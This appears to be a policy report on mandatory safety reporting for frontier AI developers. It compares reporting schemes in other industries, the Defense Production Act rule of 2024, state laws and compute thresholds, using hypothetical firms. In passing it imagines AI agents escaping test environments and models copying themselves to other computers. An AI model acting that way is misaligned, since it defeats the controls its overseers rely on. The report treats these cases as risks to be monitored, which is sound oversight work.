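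NHTSA does not make companies report how many vehicles they operate or how far those vehicles travel, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from these reports. A company with good sensors may also report more crashes than one that hears about them only from customers. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) argues that a regulator can use such reports for surveillance, but that comparing the safety of two systems takes a separate design with a measure of exposure.

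*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) does without the missing mileage by comparing only the kinds of crashes that automated vehicles and human drivers have. From 2021 to 2024, the share of crashes that involved a single vehicle was 0.19 to 0.56 times as large for driverless vehicles as for human drivers, depending on which crashes Jang counted. These shares don't measure how often driverless vehicles or human drivers crash.

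Even this limited comparison had problems. Waymo files "None" for the operator of a driverless car, while its competitor Cruise recorded a remote operator. Selecting "None" for those years returns 455 Waymo crashes and one from all other companies combined. Companies also tow cars that can't resume driving autonomously, however slight the damage, so a tow is a poor measure of how severe the crash was. In 512 crashes, a separate field on the form named a police agency, but in at least 237 of those the company's written description did not mention the police.

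Cruise made a much worse omission when it failed to report that one of its driverless cars had dragged a pedestrian. On 2 October 2023 the car hit the pedestrian, whom another vehicle had knocked into its path. It stopped, then moved again and dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet. NHTSA found the omission by watching video it had requested, without which it would have had only Cruise's account. NHTSA's settlement document records that Cruise had handed over a recording on the day it filed its first report. Cruise paid NHTSA $1.5 million and had to start reporting its mileage and fleet size. The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* records that Cruise also admitted filing a false report to influence the investigation and paid a further $500,000.

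### Aviation: protection in return for candour

On 1 December 1974 the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control, descended too early and hit a mountaintop in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake at the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots but had no system for warning pilots at other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

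The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a voluntary reporting programme in 1975. It failed because pilots did not want to confess to the agency that could punish them, and because they thought the FAA had misused data from an earlier study of near collisions. In 1976 the FAA handed the job of collecting reports to NASA, which had no power to punish anyone and could act as an "honest broker" (Eisenbraun, 1980, *The Aviation Safety Reporting System*).

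If a pilot drops below the assigned altitude by mistake and reports it to NASA within ten days, the FAA may still find a violation, but it will not fine the pilot or suspend their licence. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* lists the conditions: the violation was inadvertent, it did not involve a crime or an accident, and the FAA had not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years. NASA's analysts may phone the pilot for details. They then remove all identifying details, return the strip of the report that bears the pilot's name as proof of filing, and destroy the original.

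The first version of the bargain protected everyone involved in an incident if any one of them reported it. In 1979 the FAA's head, Langhorne Bond, tried to abolish this "blanket immunity" because it interfered with enforcement, but he compromised after pilots' groups protested. Today the waiver protects only people who file a report.

NASA received about 400 reports a month at first and now generally receives more than 10,000. Air traffic has grown since 1976 and filing has become easier, so protecting people who report can't explain the whole increase, but the FAA's own programme had produced almost no reports. Because the scheme is voluntary, it has no compliance rate to measure. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, warned in *Near Mid-Air Collisions* (1989) that a count of near collisions is a limited guide to safety, because officials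 know only about the ones people report.

NASA has passed on more than 8,150 alerts from 2.3 million reports, about one for every 280, but it can't correct hazards and relies on the FAA, airports and manufacturers to act. In January 2025 an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026), from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, found that the FAA already had data showing repeated close encounters between helicopters and aeroplanes there but did not analyse it adequately or act in time. The NTSB included the failure to review available data in the probable cause. In testimony to Congress, the board's chairwoman listed the lack of proactive data sharing and analysis among the safety issues (Homendy (2026), in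 *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*).

### Banks: reporting on the customer

US banks must file a routine report on any cash transaction above $10,000. Suppose the owner of a small laundry deposits $9,500 in cash every weekday and seems to be staying just below that threshold. The bank's software flags the account and an analyst reviews it. If the analyst finds no credible explanation, the bank files a suspicious activity report.

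Banks' duty to report suspicious transactions comes from the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 and later amendments. A bank has to report a transaction, generally of $5,000 or more, if it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that the money comes from crime, that the customer is trying to evade the act, or that the transaction has no apparent lawful purpose. It has to file the report within 30 days of detecting the facts, or 60 if it can't identify a suspect. The report goes to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury, which keeps it in a database that police and prosecutors can search. Bank regulators inspect each bank's monitoring system and review a sample of its reporting decisions.

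The bank may not tell the customer about the report, because a launderer who knew of it could move the money or destroy records before investigators arrived. In return, the law protects the bank from customer lawsuits over the report. The bank can still ask the laundry's owner where the cash comes from, as long as it doesn't reveal that it has filed or may file a report.

FinCEN received about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in the 2023 fiscal year, along with nearly 21 million reports of large cash transactions. Many of the suspicions are weak, because a regulator can punish a bank for missing a launderer, but a bank that files a needless report loses only the time it took to write. The economist Előd Takáts modelled this problem in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011). In his model, banks report more doubtful transactions as fines for missed cases rise, and beyond a certain point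 higher fines make the reports less useful because investigators can no longer tell which ones matter.

Estimates of how many reports investigators use depend on what counts as use. In a 2018 survey by the Bank Policy Institute, an industry group, 19 banks had reviewed about 16 million alerts in a year and filed some 640,000 suspicious activity reports, one for every 25 alerts. Among the banks that kept track, a median of 4 percent of reports led investigators to come back with questions. Banks have an interest in a low figure because they want lighter duties. The survey also misses some use, because investigators can search the database without contacting the bank. The GAO's *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020) estimated that 72 percent of investigative staff at six federal agencies had used Bank Secrecy Act reports in their work between 2015 and 2018. Both figures can be true, since a report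 may go unread for years and then help when its subject turns up in another case.

Banks that neglect the duty can face large penalties. In October 2024 TD Bank's American business pleaded guilty to conspiring to launder money, among other charges, and agreed to pay about $3.1 billion to the Justice Department and regulators. A banking regulator also capped the size of the business. Between January 2018 and April 2024 it had left 92 percent of its transaction volume, about $18.3 trillion, unmonitored because its automatic system excluded most cheques and all domestic electronic transfers of a common type. Three money-laundering networks moved more than $670 million through its accounts.

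The authorities could show that TD Bank held the records and had chosen not to look at most of them, so they did not have to prove that it had recognised each suspicious transaction and failed to report it.

### Which features carry over to AI

| Scheme | Who reports | Trigger | Who checks | Share that comply | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical trial results | Trial sponsors | 12 months after final data | FDA; anyone can consult the registry | 41% on time, 64% in all (2020 study) | No fines by April 2026 |
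| Chemical risks | Makers, processors, distributors | Evidence of substantial risk | EPA, if it learns of the evidence | Unknown | DuPont withheld data for almost 20 years |
| Automated vehicle crashes | 106 named companies | Crash of a set severity | NHTSA | Unknown | Defect investigations, but no crash rates |
| Aviation incidents | Individuals, voluntarily | An incident or hazard | NASA analysts | Not applicable | Over 10,000 reports a month |
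| Suspicious transactions | Banks and other financial firms | Suspicion, generally from $5,000 | Regulators | Unknown | 4.6 million reports in 2023, many of little use |

Clinical trials are the only one of the five for which outsiders can work out a compliance rate, because sponsors register trials before they know the results. Harrow could likewise register its planned tests before training starts in February. If it listed a test on biological weapons and sent no result by June, the regulator would know which result to ask for. Harrow could still plan too few tests, but that would be visible from the start.

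An AI law could also copy the vehicle order's use of physical events to trigger reports. A company can't plausibly dispute that an air bag deployed, whereas it can argue for years about whether a risk is substantial. "An agent gained access to a computer outside the test environment" is almost as clear a trigger. Incident counts also need a measure of exposure, which NHTSA failed to require. A regulator can't meaningfully compare three escapes at Harrow with one at a rival without knowing how many hours each company's agents ran. Cruise's written account was false by omission, so an AI regulator would want the logs of a serious incident as well as the developer's description.

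Aviation's protection for those who report suits individuals better than companies. An engineer at Harrow who skipped a safety check by mistake might admit it to a body that can't punish anyone, and might also pass on the kind of internal warning that OpenAI's executives reportedly dismissed before the 2026 intrusions. A waiver for Harrow itself would be much riskier, because a company could escape the penalty by reporting a danger it had known about for years. There are also few frontier developers, so removing names from a report might not hide its source.

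Bank reporting transfers least well, although some proposals would treat cloud providers like banks. A bank can see who paid whom, how much and when, even if it has to guess why. Tarn can check who Harrow is, but it may see only that a cluster is drawing a lot of power, so it can't pick out a dangerous training run as a bank picks out the laundry's deposits. If the law punished Tarn for missing one, it would be safest for Tarn to report every large customer, and the regulator would learn little more than it could from a list of Tarn's contracts. Prosecutors also could not build a case against Tarn like the one against TD Bank, which ignored records it held, because Tarn would not have had such records.

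AI tests also lack an agreed pass mark. The NSA has its classified cyber benchmark, but no public standard defines how much help with a pathogen is too much. If Harrow had to report only failed tests, it could decide what counts as failing, much as section 8(e) left DuPont to judge its own data. Under a rule modelled on clinical trials, Harrow would have to report the results once it finished the tests, whatever they showed.

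## Choosing the legal power: the Defense Production Act and the 2024 proposed rule

Commerce needed legal authority to make Harrow report its test results. Congress had passed no law on frontier models when President Biden sought such reports in 2023, so he relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law about military supply. This allowed Commerce to send out its first questions within three months. But it also tied the scheme to national defence, and the next president could cancel it by signing an order.

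### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in September 1950 to help the Truman administration supply the Korean War. Three of its original seven titles remain in force, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). Title I lets the president require companies to fill government orders before others. If a foundry has promised its castings to a carmaker and the army needs castings too, an official can put a priority rating on the army's order, and the foundry must fill it first. Title III lets the government help companies expand supply with loans, loan guarantees, purchases and subsidies. Title VII contains definitions and general powers, including the power to collect information.

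The act's definition of national defence extends beyond weapons to energy production, homeland security, space and the protection of critical infrastructure. Presidents have used the act to speed up deliveries of vaccines and baby formula. Biden used it to pay for clean energy technology, over objections from some members of Congress. Trump used it in June 2026 to replace weapons used up in the war with Iran, according to The National's *Trump uses Cold War-era law to boost US weapon supplies* (2026). By October, his administration was putting the act's funds into a pipeline to carry gas from Pennsylvania to New York, according to Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026).

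The libertarian Cato Institute objects to this breadth. In *The Defense Production Act*, Grabow (2026) calls the law "a general-purpose tool of presidential economic intervention". He mainly criticizes subsidies, but a judge who shared his objection would probably scrutinize a rule on AI testing too.

### What section 705 allows

Section 705 of the Defense Production Act, printed in the U.S. Code as *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*, entitles the president to obtain information from any person "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". The president can require reports and record-keeping, inspect books and premises, and take sworn testimony. Presidents have delegated this power to the Commerce Department, whose Bureau of Industry and Security uses it to survey industries. In 2003 Congress added a sentence confirming that the power covers studies of whether American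 industry can support the national defence.

In principle, officials could demand Harrow's test logs as well as a summary. Harrow could keep the originals on site if it supplied a certified copy or agreed with the government on what the logs contained. The second option would suit a company that feared leaks, because the most dangerous details would not have to leave the site.

Two conditions limit the power. The information has to be "necessary or appropriate" for enforcing or administering the act, though the president decides "in his discretion" whether it is. The president must also issue regulations ensuring that a competent authority defines an inquiry's scope and purpose before it starts, and that no federal or other responsible agency already has adequate data. In 2024 Commerce could easily meet the requirement about existing data. Today a developer might object that California already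 collects its incident reports and risk summaries, although California does not ask for everything Commerce wanted.

The penalties are small for a company of Harrow's size. Anyone convicted of wilfully refusing to comply faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. Harrow pays about $200,000 an hour for its chips, so the maximum fine equals three minutes of that spending. The general federal sentencing law can raise the maximum for a company to $200,000, or one hour of spending. Executives would worry more about prison, but prosecutors would have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the refusal was wilful. Officials would be more effective if they asked a federal court to order compliance, because a company that defies the court risks punishment for contempt.

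Section 705 also protects the information companies hand over. If Harrow asks for confidential treatment, officials may not publish or disclose its information unless the president determines that withholding it is contrary to the interest of the national defence. An official who wilfully leaks it risks the same fine and prison term as a company that refuses to answer. This would reassure Harrow, but it would hinder one of the main uses of a report. If the May tests showed that the model could break into hospital networks, Commerce could not pass the results to hospitals without Harrow's agreement or a decision by the president.

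Other governments have similar powers. Canada's Defence Production Act lets the government collect information from businesses and restricts disclosure of what an individual business has supplied. The EU's Chips Act of 2023 lets the European Commission demand production data from semiconductor companies, but only during a declared supply crisis.

### From executive order to survey

Section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110 applied this power to AI by directing Commerce to require information from companies developing, or intending to develop, "dual-use foundation models". These are large general-purpose models, with at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), that perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order's examples were helping non-experts make biological or other weapons of mass destruction, automating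 powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards to keep users from accessing those abilities.

A company can't know whether a model meets that description until it has built and tested the model. The order therefore also set provisional technical thresholds, which Commerce could revise. They included 10^26 operations for most models and 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA.

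Commerce had 90 days to start collecting the information. On 26 January 2024, two days before the deadline, it sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing such models or planning to. Three days later, Boak (2024) covered the start of the reports in *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*.

A survey was quick, but it could reach only companies that Commerce already knew about. If Harrow had been founded in February 2024 and had kept quiet about its plans, Commerce would not have sent it the questions. A standing rule would require every company above the threshold to report without being asked. Commerce proposed one on 11 September 2024 and gave the public until 11 October to comment.

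### The proposed rule, step by step

The proposed rule applied to "covered U.S. persons", a term that included American citizens and permanent residents, organisations formed under US law, their foreign branches, and any individual in the United States (Federal Register, 2024). It covered universities as well as companies, but not a German company that trained a model from Berlin on Tarn's American chips. Commerce hoped to learn about such customers through a separate rule for cloud providers, based on emergency economic powers.

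A covered person had to notify Commerce if it was conducting a training run of more than 10^26 operations or planned to start one within six months. A separate survey was to cover models trained on biological sequences, which had a lower threshold.

Notices would have been due by email on 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October. Harrow decided in September on its February run, so it would have had to notify Commerce by 15 October. Commerce would then have sent questions, which Harrow would have had 30 days to answer. If officials found a notice or an answer incomplete, Harrow would have had 14 days to correct it. It would have had seven days to respond to questions that only clarified an earlier answer, though it could have asked for more time.

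Commerce's questions had to cover four subjects:

- training under way or planned, and how the company protected it from sophisticated attackers
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how they protected them
- the results of red-team tests, and what the company had done to meet its safety objectives
- other information on the model's safety and reliability, or on risks to national security

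In October, Harrow would have had plans and security arrangements to describe but no test results. Its testers would finish at the end of May, between the April and July notices. If Commerce sent its next questions on 20 July, Harrow could answer as late as 19 August, about two months after releasing the model. Officials might have got the results sooner by asking a follow-up question in June, but the rule did not require Harrow to report them before release. This was a serious weakness in a system meant to warn the government about dangerous abilities, and a deadline tied to the end of testing would have fixed it.

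Commerce expected the reporting requirement to create little work. It estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models or clusters, and that together they would spend 5,000 hours a year on the reports. Split among 15 companies, that is 333 hours each, or about eight weeks of one person's time. All or nearly all models then in use had been trained with less compute than the threshold of 10^26 operations.

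### What a cluster owner had to report

The second trigger was acquiring, developing or coming into possession of a large computing cluster. A cluster counted if its theoretical maximum for AI training was more than 10^20 operations per second and its machines were linked by a data centre network faster than 300 gigabits per second. The links could be indirect, so if machine A had a fast connection to B, and B to C, all three belonged to the same cluster.

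These terms differed from the executive order's, which had set the network speed at 100 gigabits per second and counted only machines in a single data centre. The proposed rule had no single-data-centre condition, so an owner could not avoid it by splitting a cluster between two neighbouring buildings with a fast link. The rule also measured computing speed without "sparsity", a technique that lets some chips run faster by skipping zeros. Manufacturers sometimes advertise the higher speed that sparsity allows.

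Tarn's cluster just met the order's threshold but would have fallen just short of the rule's. If Tarn had added one more rack of chips, it would have had to notify Commerce of the cluster under the rule.

Tarn would not have had to report Harrow's training run or say that Harrow was a customer. Under the order and the rule, a cluster owner would have had to answer the questions about training, weights and red-team results only if it was developing such a model itself. The rule allowed Commerce to add questions beyond the four subjects, so an official might have asked Tarn who was renting the machines, but Tarn could not have described a model it had never seen.

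This made the two sets of reports hard to check against each other. Commerce would have learned from Tarn's notice that a cluster in, say, Ohio was big enough to train a frontier model, but not that someone had kept it busy from February to April. If Harrow had failed to report its run, Tarn's filing would not have exposed the omission. At most, Commerce would have had a list of places where a large run was possible and could have asked about each one.

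The rule also left "possession" undefined. Harrow had exclusive use of Tarn's cluster for three months, so a cautious lawyer might have told it to report the cluster as well as the training run. Reports from both companies would have done no harm, but Commerce would have had to recognize that they described the same cluster.

### Is a permanent rule still a survey?

The bureau normally uses section 705 for much more modest surveys. In November 2026, for example, it and the Pentagon announced a survey of about 500 manufacturing entities to find out how the cost and time of approval hold back 3D printing in the defence industry, according to Newsroom America. In a typical survey, the bureau asks a chosen group of firms about staff, suppliers, finances and production. The AI rule had no end date, would have applied to companies that did not yet exist, and would have required them to report whether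 a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

An opponent could argue that Commerce was using a power Congress gave it to study industries to supervise the AI industry. Commerce's plan to collect the AI reports under the approval it already held for its ordinary industry surveys gives this argument some support. Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, the government can't punish anyone for ignoring its questions unless the White House budget office has approved them and issued a control number.

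Commerce based its reply partly on the wording of section 705, which allows the president to act "by regulation" and to "require such reports and the keeping of such records" as are needed to administer the act. Under the sentence from 2003, this power "includes" industry studies, so they are one example of its use and not its limit. Commerce also cited military need. Manufacturers were already putting AI into aircraft, tanks, missile launchers, satellites and cybersecurity software, and the technology was changing so fast that Commerce wanted an "ongoing assessment" of the industry.

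The government has the stronger argument on repeated reports, because a law that permits regulations and record-keeping plainly allows more than a single questionnaire. The reports' subject matter is harder to defend. A count of developers and clusters helps officials decide whether the country needs more of either, and the act gives them money to carry out that decision. Whether Harrow's model can copy itself to another computer has less to do with supply. Using such results to plan countermeasures fits the act, but Commerce also wanted them so that it could "ensure that adequate safeguards are in place", and the act gives the government no obvious power to impose safeguards on a developer. Commerce's fourth subject, other information on safety and reliability, would have been the easiest to challenge.

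The Supreme Court's decision in *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950), issued the year the act passed, would have helped the government. The court held that an agency may demand reports if the inquiry is within its authority, the demand is not too indefinite, and the information is reasonably relevant. The test is lenient, but it still depends on what the agency has authority to investigate.

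### How courts now read agency powers

For forty years, federal judges usually accepted an agency's reading of an ambiguous law if it was reasonable. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, less than three months before Commerce proposed its rule. Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means. If Harrow had sued, Commerce could not have won merely by showing that its reading of section 705 was reasonable.

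Under the "major questions" doctrine, which the Supreme Court applied in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress to claim a power of vast economic and political significance. The court has also been unwilling to find large new powers in old emergency laws. In *Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026), it held that a 1977 law allowing the president to "regulate" imports in an emergency did not let him impose tariffs. A challenger would argue that Congress was thinking of steel and ammunition when it passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, and never decided that Commerce should oversee AI.

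No court heard these arguments about the AI rule, but the government would have had good replies. In *Loper Bright*, the Supreme Court recognised that Congress sometimes gives an agency discretion, and it mentioned the word "appropriate" as a sign of this. Section 705 contains that word and adds "in his discretion". On the major questions doctrine, the government could have pointed to its own estimate of at most 15 companies and 5,000 hours, and noted that the rule would not have stopped Harrow from training or releasing anything.

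Those replies are probably enough to justify a duty to report. They would be much weaker if an administration tried to base a licensing system on section 705, because a power to obtain information does not include a power to refuse permission. If a president used the reports to pressure companies into delaying releases, it would also be harder to believe that the rule is modest.

### Compelled speech

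The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to restrict it. A developer could argue that having to report on its model's dangers forces it to express a view on a disputed subject. *X Corp. v. Bonta*, decided a week before Commerce published its proposal, gave this objection some support. California had required large social media companies to report to its attorney general on how they defined and handled content such as hate speech and disinformation. A federal appeals court blocked that part of the law because it probably compelled companies to speak on controversial subjects.

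The government would have had an answer here too. Courts are more tolerant of rules that require plain facts from businesses, and a test score is closer to a plain fact than a definition of hate speech is. California's attorney general also had to publish the companies' reports, whereas Commerce had to keep Harrow's confidential. In *Full Value Advisors v. SEC* (2011), another appeals court rejected an investment manager's challenge to a requirement that it file its holdings with the Securities and Exchange Commission, partly because the public would not see the filing.

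The objection is therefore stronger against questions that require a judgement than against questions of fact. "How many of these 200 requests for help with a pathogen did the model answer?" has a factual answer, but "What risks does your model present to national security?" requires a judgement, and Harrow might sincerely believe the answer is none. Commerce could have lowered the legal risk by asking mostly for methods and results and leaving the conclusions to its own staff. A state that makes developers publish their thinking about catastrophic risk is more exposed to this objection than Commerce was.

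### Revocation and the act's uncertain future

Commerce had not issued a final rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, about three months after the comment period closed. Because the rule was still a proposal, the new administration did not have to repeal it. Repealing a final rule would normally have required the administration to propose the repeal, take comments and give reasons that could survive in court.

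Revoking the order did not change section 705. A president who wanted test reports could issue a new order on the same basis, and Commerce could send developers another survey without waiting for a rule, as long as the act was still in force.

At the start of December 2026 the Defense Production Act is still in force, but most of it is due to expire on 11 December. Most of the act has always had an expiry date, which Congress has extended at least 53 times. The act lapsed in October and November 2025, and Congress then renewed it first to January 2026 and then to September. A stopgap spending law moved the date from 30 September to 11 December 2026, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026). GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reports that the Senate passed the stopgap 90 to 6 and the House 370 to 48, and that it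 became law in early September.

It is unclear whether the information power would end on 11 December if the act were not extended again. Section 705 grants the power while the act is in effect "and for a period of two years thereafter". But the act's expiry clause also covers section 705, and the Congressional Research Service does not include that section among the few provisions that survive. A developer that received a survey on 12 December could argue that Commerce had no authority to send it, and Commerce could cite the two extra years. A developer that refused a survey before the act lapsed could still be prosecuted, because section 706 preserves prosecutions for offences committed before the act ends.

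The House is considering a longer extension, H.R. 7688, which would keep the act in force until 30 September 2031, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). The Financial Services Committee approved it by 41 votes to none in April, but by mid-August nobody had introduced a Senate version. The House bill would raise the maximum fine for refusing to provide information from $10,000 to $100,000, and the fine for leaking it by the same amount. It would also set up a subcommittee to study how emerging technology, including AI, affects activities essential to national defence. The Congressional Research Service's summary lists no reporting duty for AI developers.

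That bill would be a convenient place to add a sentence to section 705 authorising regular reports on the training and testing of frontier models. The addition would settle the argument about surveys and most of the argument about major questions, but it would not change the low penalties or the military purpose.

### The 2026 threat against Anthropic

The act came up in a 2026 dispute with Anthropic over military use of its models, not over safety reports. In February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company an ultimatum. *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* (Grantham-Philips, 2026) connected the ultimatum with the Defense Production Act and noted that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had repeatedly raised ethical concerns about unchecked government use of AI. The Pentagon later blacklisted Anthropic from military contracts,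 a step that does not require the act. A federal appeals court upheld the blacklisting in September, according to Federal Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

An attempt to make Anthropic supply its models would presumably have relied on Title I, which lets the government require companies to fill defence orders before others. It is doubtful that this power could make a company offer a product on terms it had never offered anyone. H.R. 7688 would limit Title I to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies, so a future defence secretary could not use it in an ordinary contract dispute.

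The episode also matters for reporting, because the same act contains both powers. In the 2024 proposal, Commerce wrote that the government had to be ready to ensure that the defence industry could get the models it needed. Harrow might reasonably fear that if it reported candidly on how well its model finds software flaws, the Pentagon would use the report to decide what to order from it. Section 705 limits publication and disclosure, but it does not clearly forbid the government from using a company's information in this way. A reporting law with a civilian purpose could forbid that use.

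### A new federal statute or state law

| | Rule under section 705 | New federal statute | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who creates it | President and Commerce | Congress and president | Legislature and governor |
| Who can end it | A later administration | Congress | California, or Congress by displacing it |
| Maximum penalty | $10,000 fine, a year in prison, or both; more under general sentencing law | Whatever Congress sets | $1 million per violation |
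| Main legal weakness | Link to national defence | Compelled speech | Compelled speech and federal displacement |

A new statute would be the soundest basis. Congress could state that its purpose is public safety, so officials would not have to present a test for pathogen advice as information about military supply. It could also set civil fines large enough to matter to Harrow, allow warnings to hospitals, decide whether Tarn should report its customers, and require test results before release. But a statute would be hard to pass. Biden's order produced a survey in 88 days, while Congress has yet to enact any general reporting duty for frontier developers.

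The states have moved faster than Congress. They don't need a defence rationale, because they have general authority to protect their residents. Their laws can also affect companies in other states. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small spaces, even though nearly all the farms affected were in other states. By similar reasoning, California can probably demand reports from a Texas developer that offers its model to Californians. It would have more difficulty demanding them from Tarn if Tarn's data centre were in Ohio and neither Tarn nor Harrow did business in California. A state agency also lacks the NSA's classified knowledge of cyberattacks, so it may not recognise the most alarming result in a report.

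Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides a state law that conflicts with it, and Congress can go further by expressly displacing state rules on a subject. A rule under section 705 would probably have left California's law in force, since Harrow could have sent its notices to Commerce and still published its framework in California. The president can't displace state law by announcement. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but each of those laws stays in force until a judge blocks it or Congress overrides it.

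The FRONTIER Act would set a single national standard and override some of these state laws. Developers have a fair case for this. After the theft of its weights in March, Harrow might have to work out whether the event counted as an incident in California, New York and Illinois, and then meet a different deadline in each state where it did. Its staff could better spend that time investigating the theft. A federal agency would also receive reports from every developer, while a state receives only what its own law requires.

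The drawback of preemption is that it would remove existing state duties, and how many depends on the wording of the clause. If Congress displaced only state rules on reporting catastrophic risk, California could keep its protections for employees who raise concerns. A clause covering any state law "related to" frontier models might remove those protections too, and developers would surely argue in court for the wider reading. States would also be unable to act if a federal agency neglected its job, unless Congress let state attorneys general enforce the national standard.

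The timing of the clause matters just as much. If the president signed the bill in January, the clause took effect at once, and the responsible agency needed two years to write its rules, Harrow could lose its weights in March and not have to report the loss to anyone. The nine-year wait for fines under the clinical trials law shows that such a gap can last far longer than two years. Congress could avoid the gap by keeping each state duty in force until developers must comply with the federal duty that replaces it.

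## Choosing which developers and training runs are covered

Harrow's training run, at about 3 × 10^26 operations, is well above every compute threshold now in law. Wren, an imaginary smaller rival, is a harder case. It sold $200 million of services last year. It plans to keep its training run just under 10^26 operations and hopes to match the best models of the year before. Whether Wren has to report depends on whether lawmakers base the threshold on training compute, the company's revenue or spending, or what the model can do.

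*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes any threshold as a compromise between what ought to attract scrutiny and what officials can measure. California's Department of Technology must now advise the legislature each year on whether the state's threshold still works. The *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* lists what the department must consider, including whether a developer can tell before training that the law will apply, how simple that is to determine, and whether outsiders can verify it. Revenue does well on all three criteria. A developer can plan its training compute in advance, but outsiders have trouble checking it. A threshold based on a model's abilities would do poorly on the first criterion, because nobody knows those abilities until the model exists.

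### Estimating training compute

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To process one token, it multiplies each of its parameters by a number passing through the network and adds the result to a running total, which makes two operations per parameter. In training, the chips then pass the error in the model's prediction backwards through the network. They calculate how much each intermediate value contributed to the error, and how much each parameter did. Each of these calculations takes about two more operations per parameter, so the total is six. For N parameters and D training tokens:

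training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) uses this as the standard formula. The formula omits some smaller amounts of computation, such as that needed to relate distant tokens to one another in long texts. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and for those models N is the number of parameters used per token.

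Wren trains a model with 400 billion parameters on 40 trillion tokens. Multiplying six by the number of parameters and the number of tokens gives 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13), or 9.6 × 10^25 operations, which is 4 percent below the American threshold of 10^26.

Wren then starts reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to practice problems and Wren trains it on the results. Writing a token takes about two operations per parameter and training on it takes six, so each token takes 3.2 × 10^12 operations. Wren is 4 × 10^24 operations short of 10^26, and it reaches that total after 1.25 trillion tokens, about 3 percent of the number in its initial training. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, cited industry estimates that this later training took 10 to 20 percent of a model's total compute, a share that many observers expected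 to grow. At 10 percent, Wren's total would be 1.07 × 10^26 operations, and at 20 percent it would be 1.2 × 10^26.

California, New York, Illinois and the FRONTIER Act all count the compute used for reinforcement learning, so Wren would be a frontier developer under each of them. If they counted only the initial training, Wren could release the same model without being covered by any of them. California and New York also count intended compute, so if Wren plans the reinforcement learning from the start, their laws apply to Wren from the first day of training.

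The definitions in the three state laws don't fully settle which operations count toward the threshold. Suppose a hardware failure forces Wren to repeat 5 percent of its initial training. If the repeated work counts, Wren reaches 1.008 × 10^26 operations before any reinforcement learning. Ball and Ramakrishnan also ask whether to count the operations an older model uses to write training text for a new one, and how to treat models that keep learning after release. A developer near the threshold has an incentive to choose the answers that keep it below, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that governments with compute thresholds rely on developers' own figures. A regulator could avoid many disputes by publishing counting rules and requiring any developer that expects to pass half the threshold to file its calculation.

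### What a compute threshold catches and misses

The main case for compute thresholds comes from *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), which argues that training compute is the most suitable measure for picking out models that deserve scrutiny, because it is quantifiable and rises with a model's abilities and risks. Compute thresholds also spare small companies. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* called them the best available tool for reducing the burden of AI regulation, since a developer far below the threshold can ignore the law. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) prefers them to company-based thresholds for now, provided that lawmakers combine them with other measures.

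Compute thresholds can exclude very capable models that were trained with little compute. Rahman lists 3.3 × 10^24 operations for the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 and 3.8 × 10^25 for Meta's Llama 3.1, and cites estimates of 2.1 × 10^25 for OpenAI's GPT-4 and 6.6 × 10^25 for GPT-5. All but DeepSeek-V3 exceed the EU's threshold of 10^25, but none exceeds the American threshold of 10^26. If the estimate for GPT-5 is right, OpenAI's flagship model of 2025 fell below California's threshold, so OpenAI would not owe a frontier model's release report for it. OpenAI would still be a frontier developer if it had trained a larger model.

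Developers can also improve a model without training it on more data. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, spent longer working through a problem before answering and far outperformed earlier models in mathematics and coding. Ball and Ramakrishnan think its smaller version, o1-mini, was almost certainly trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, although it beat many larger models in those subjects. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that every existing regime counts the compute used in training but not the compute used in answering. Wren's legal position would therefore stay the same if it let its finished model run ten times longer when working out how to break into a network.

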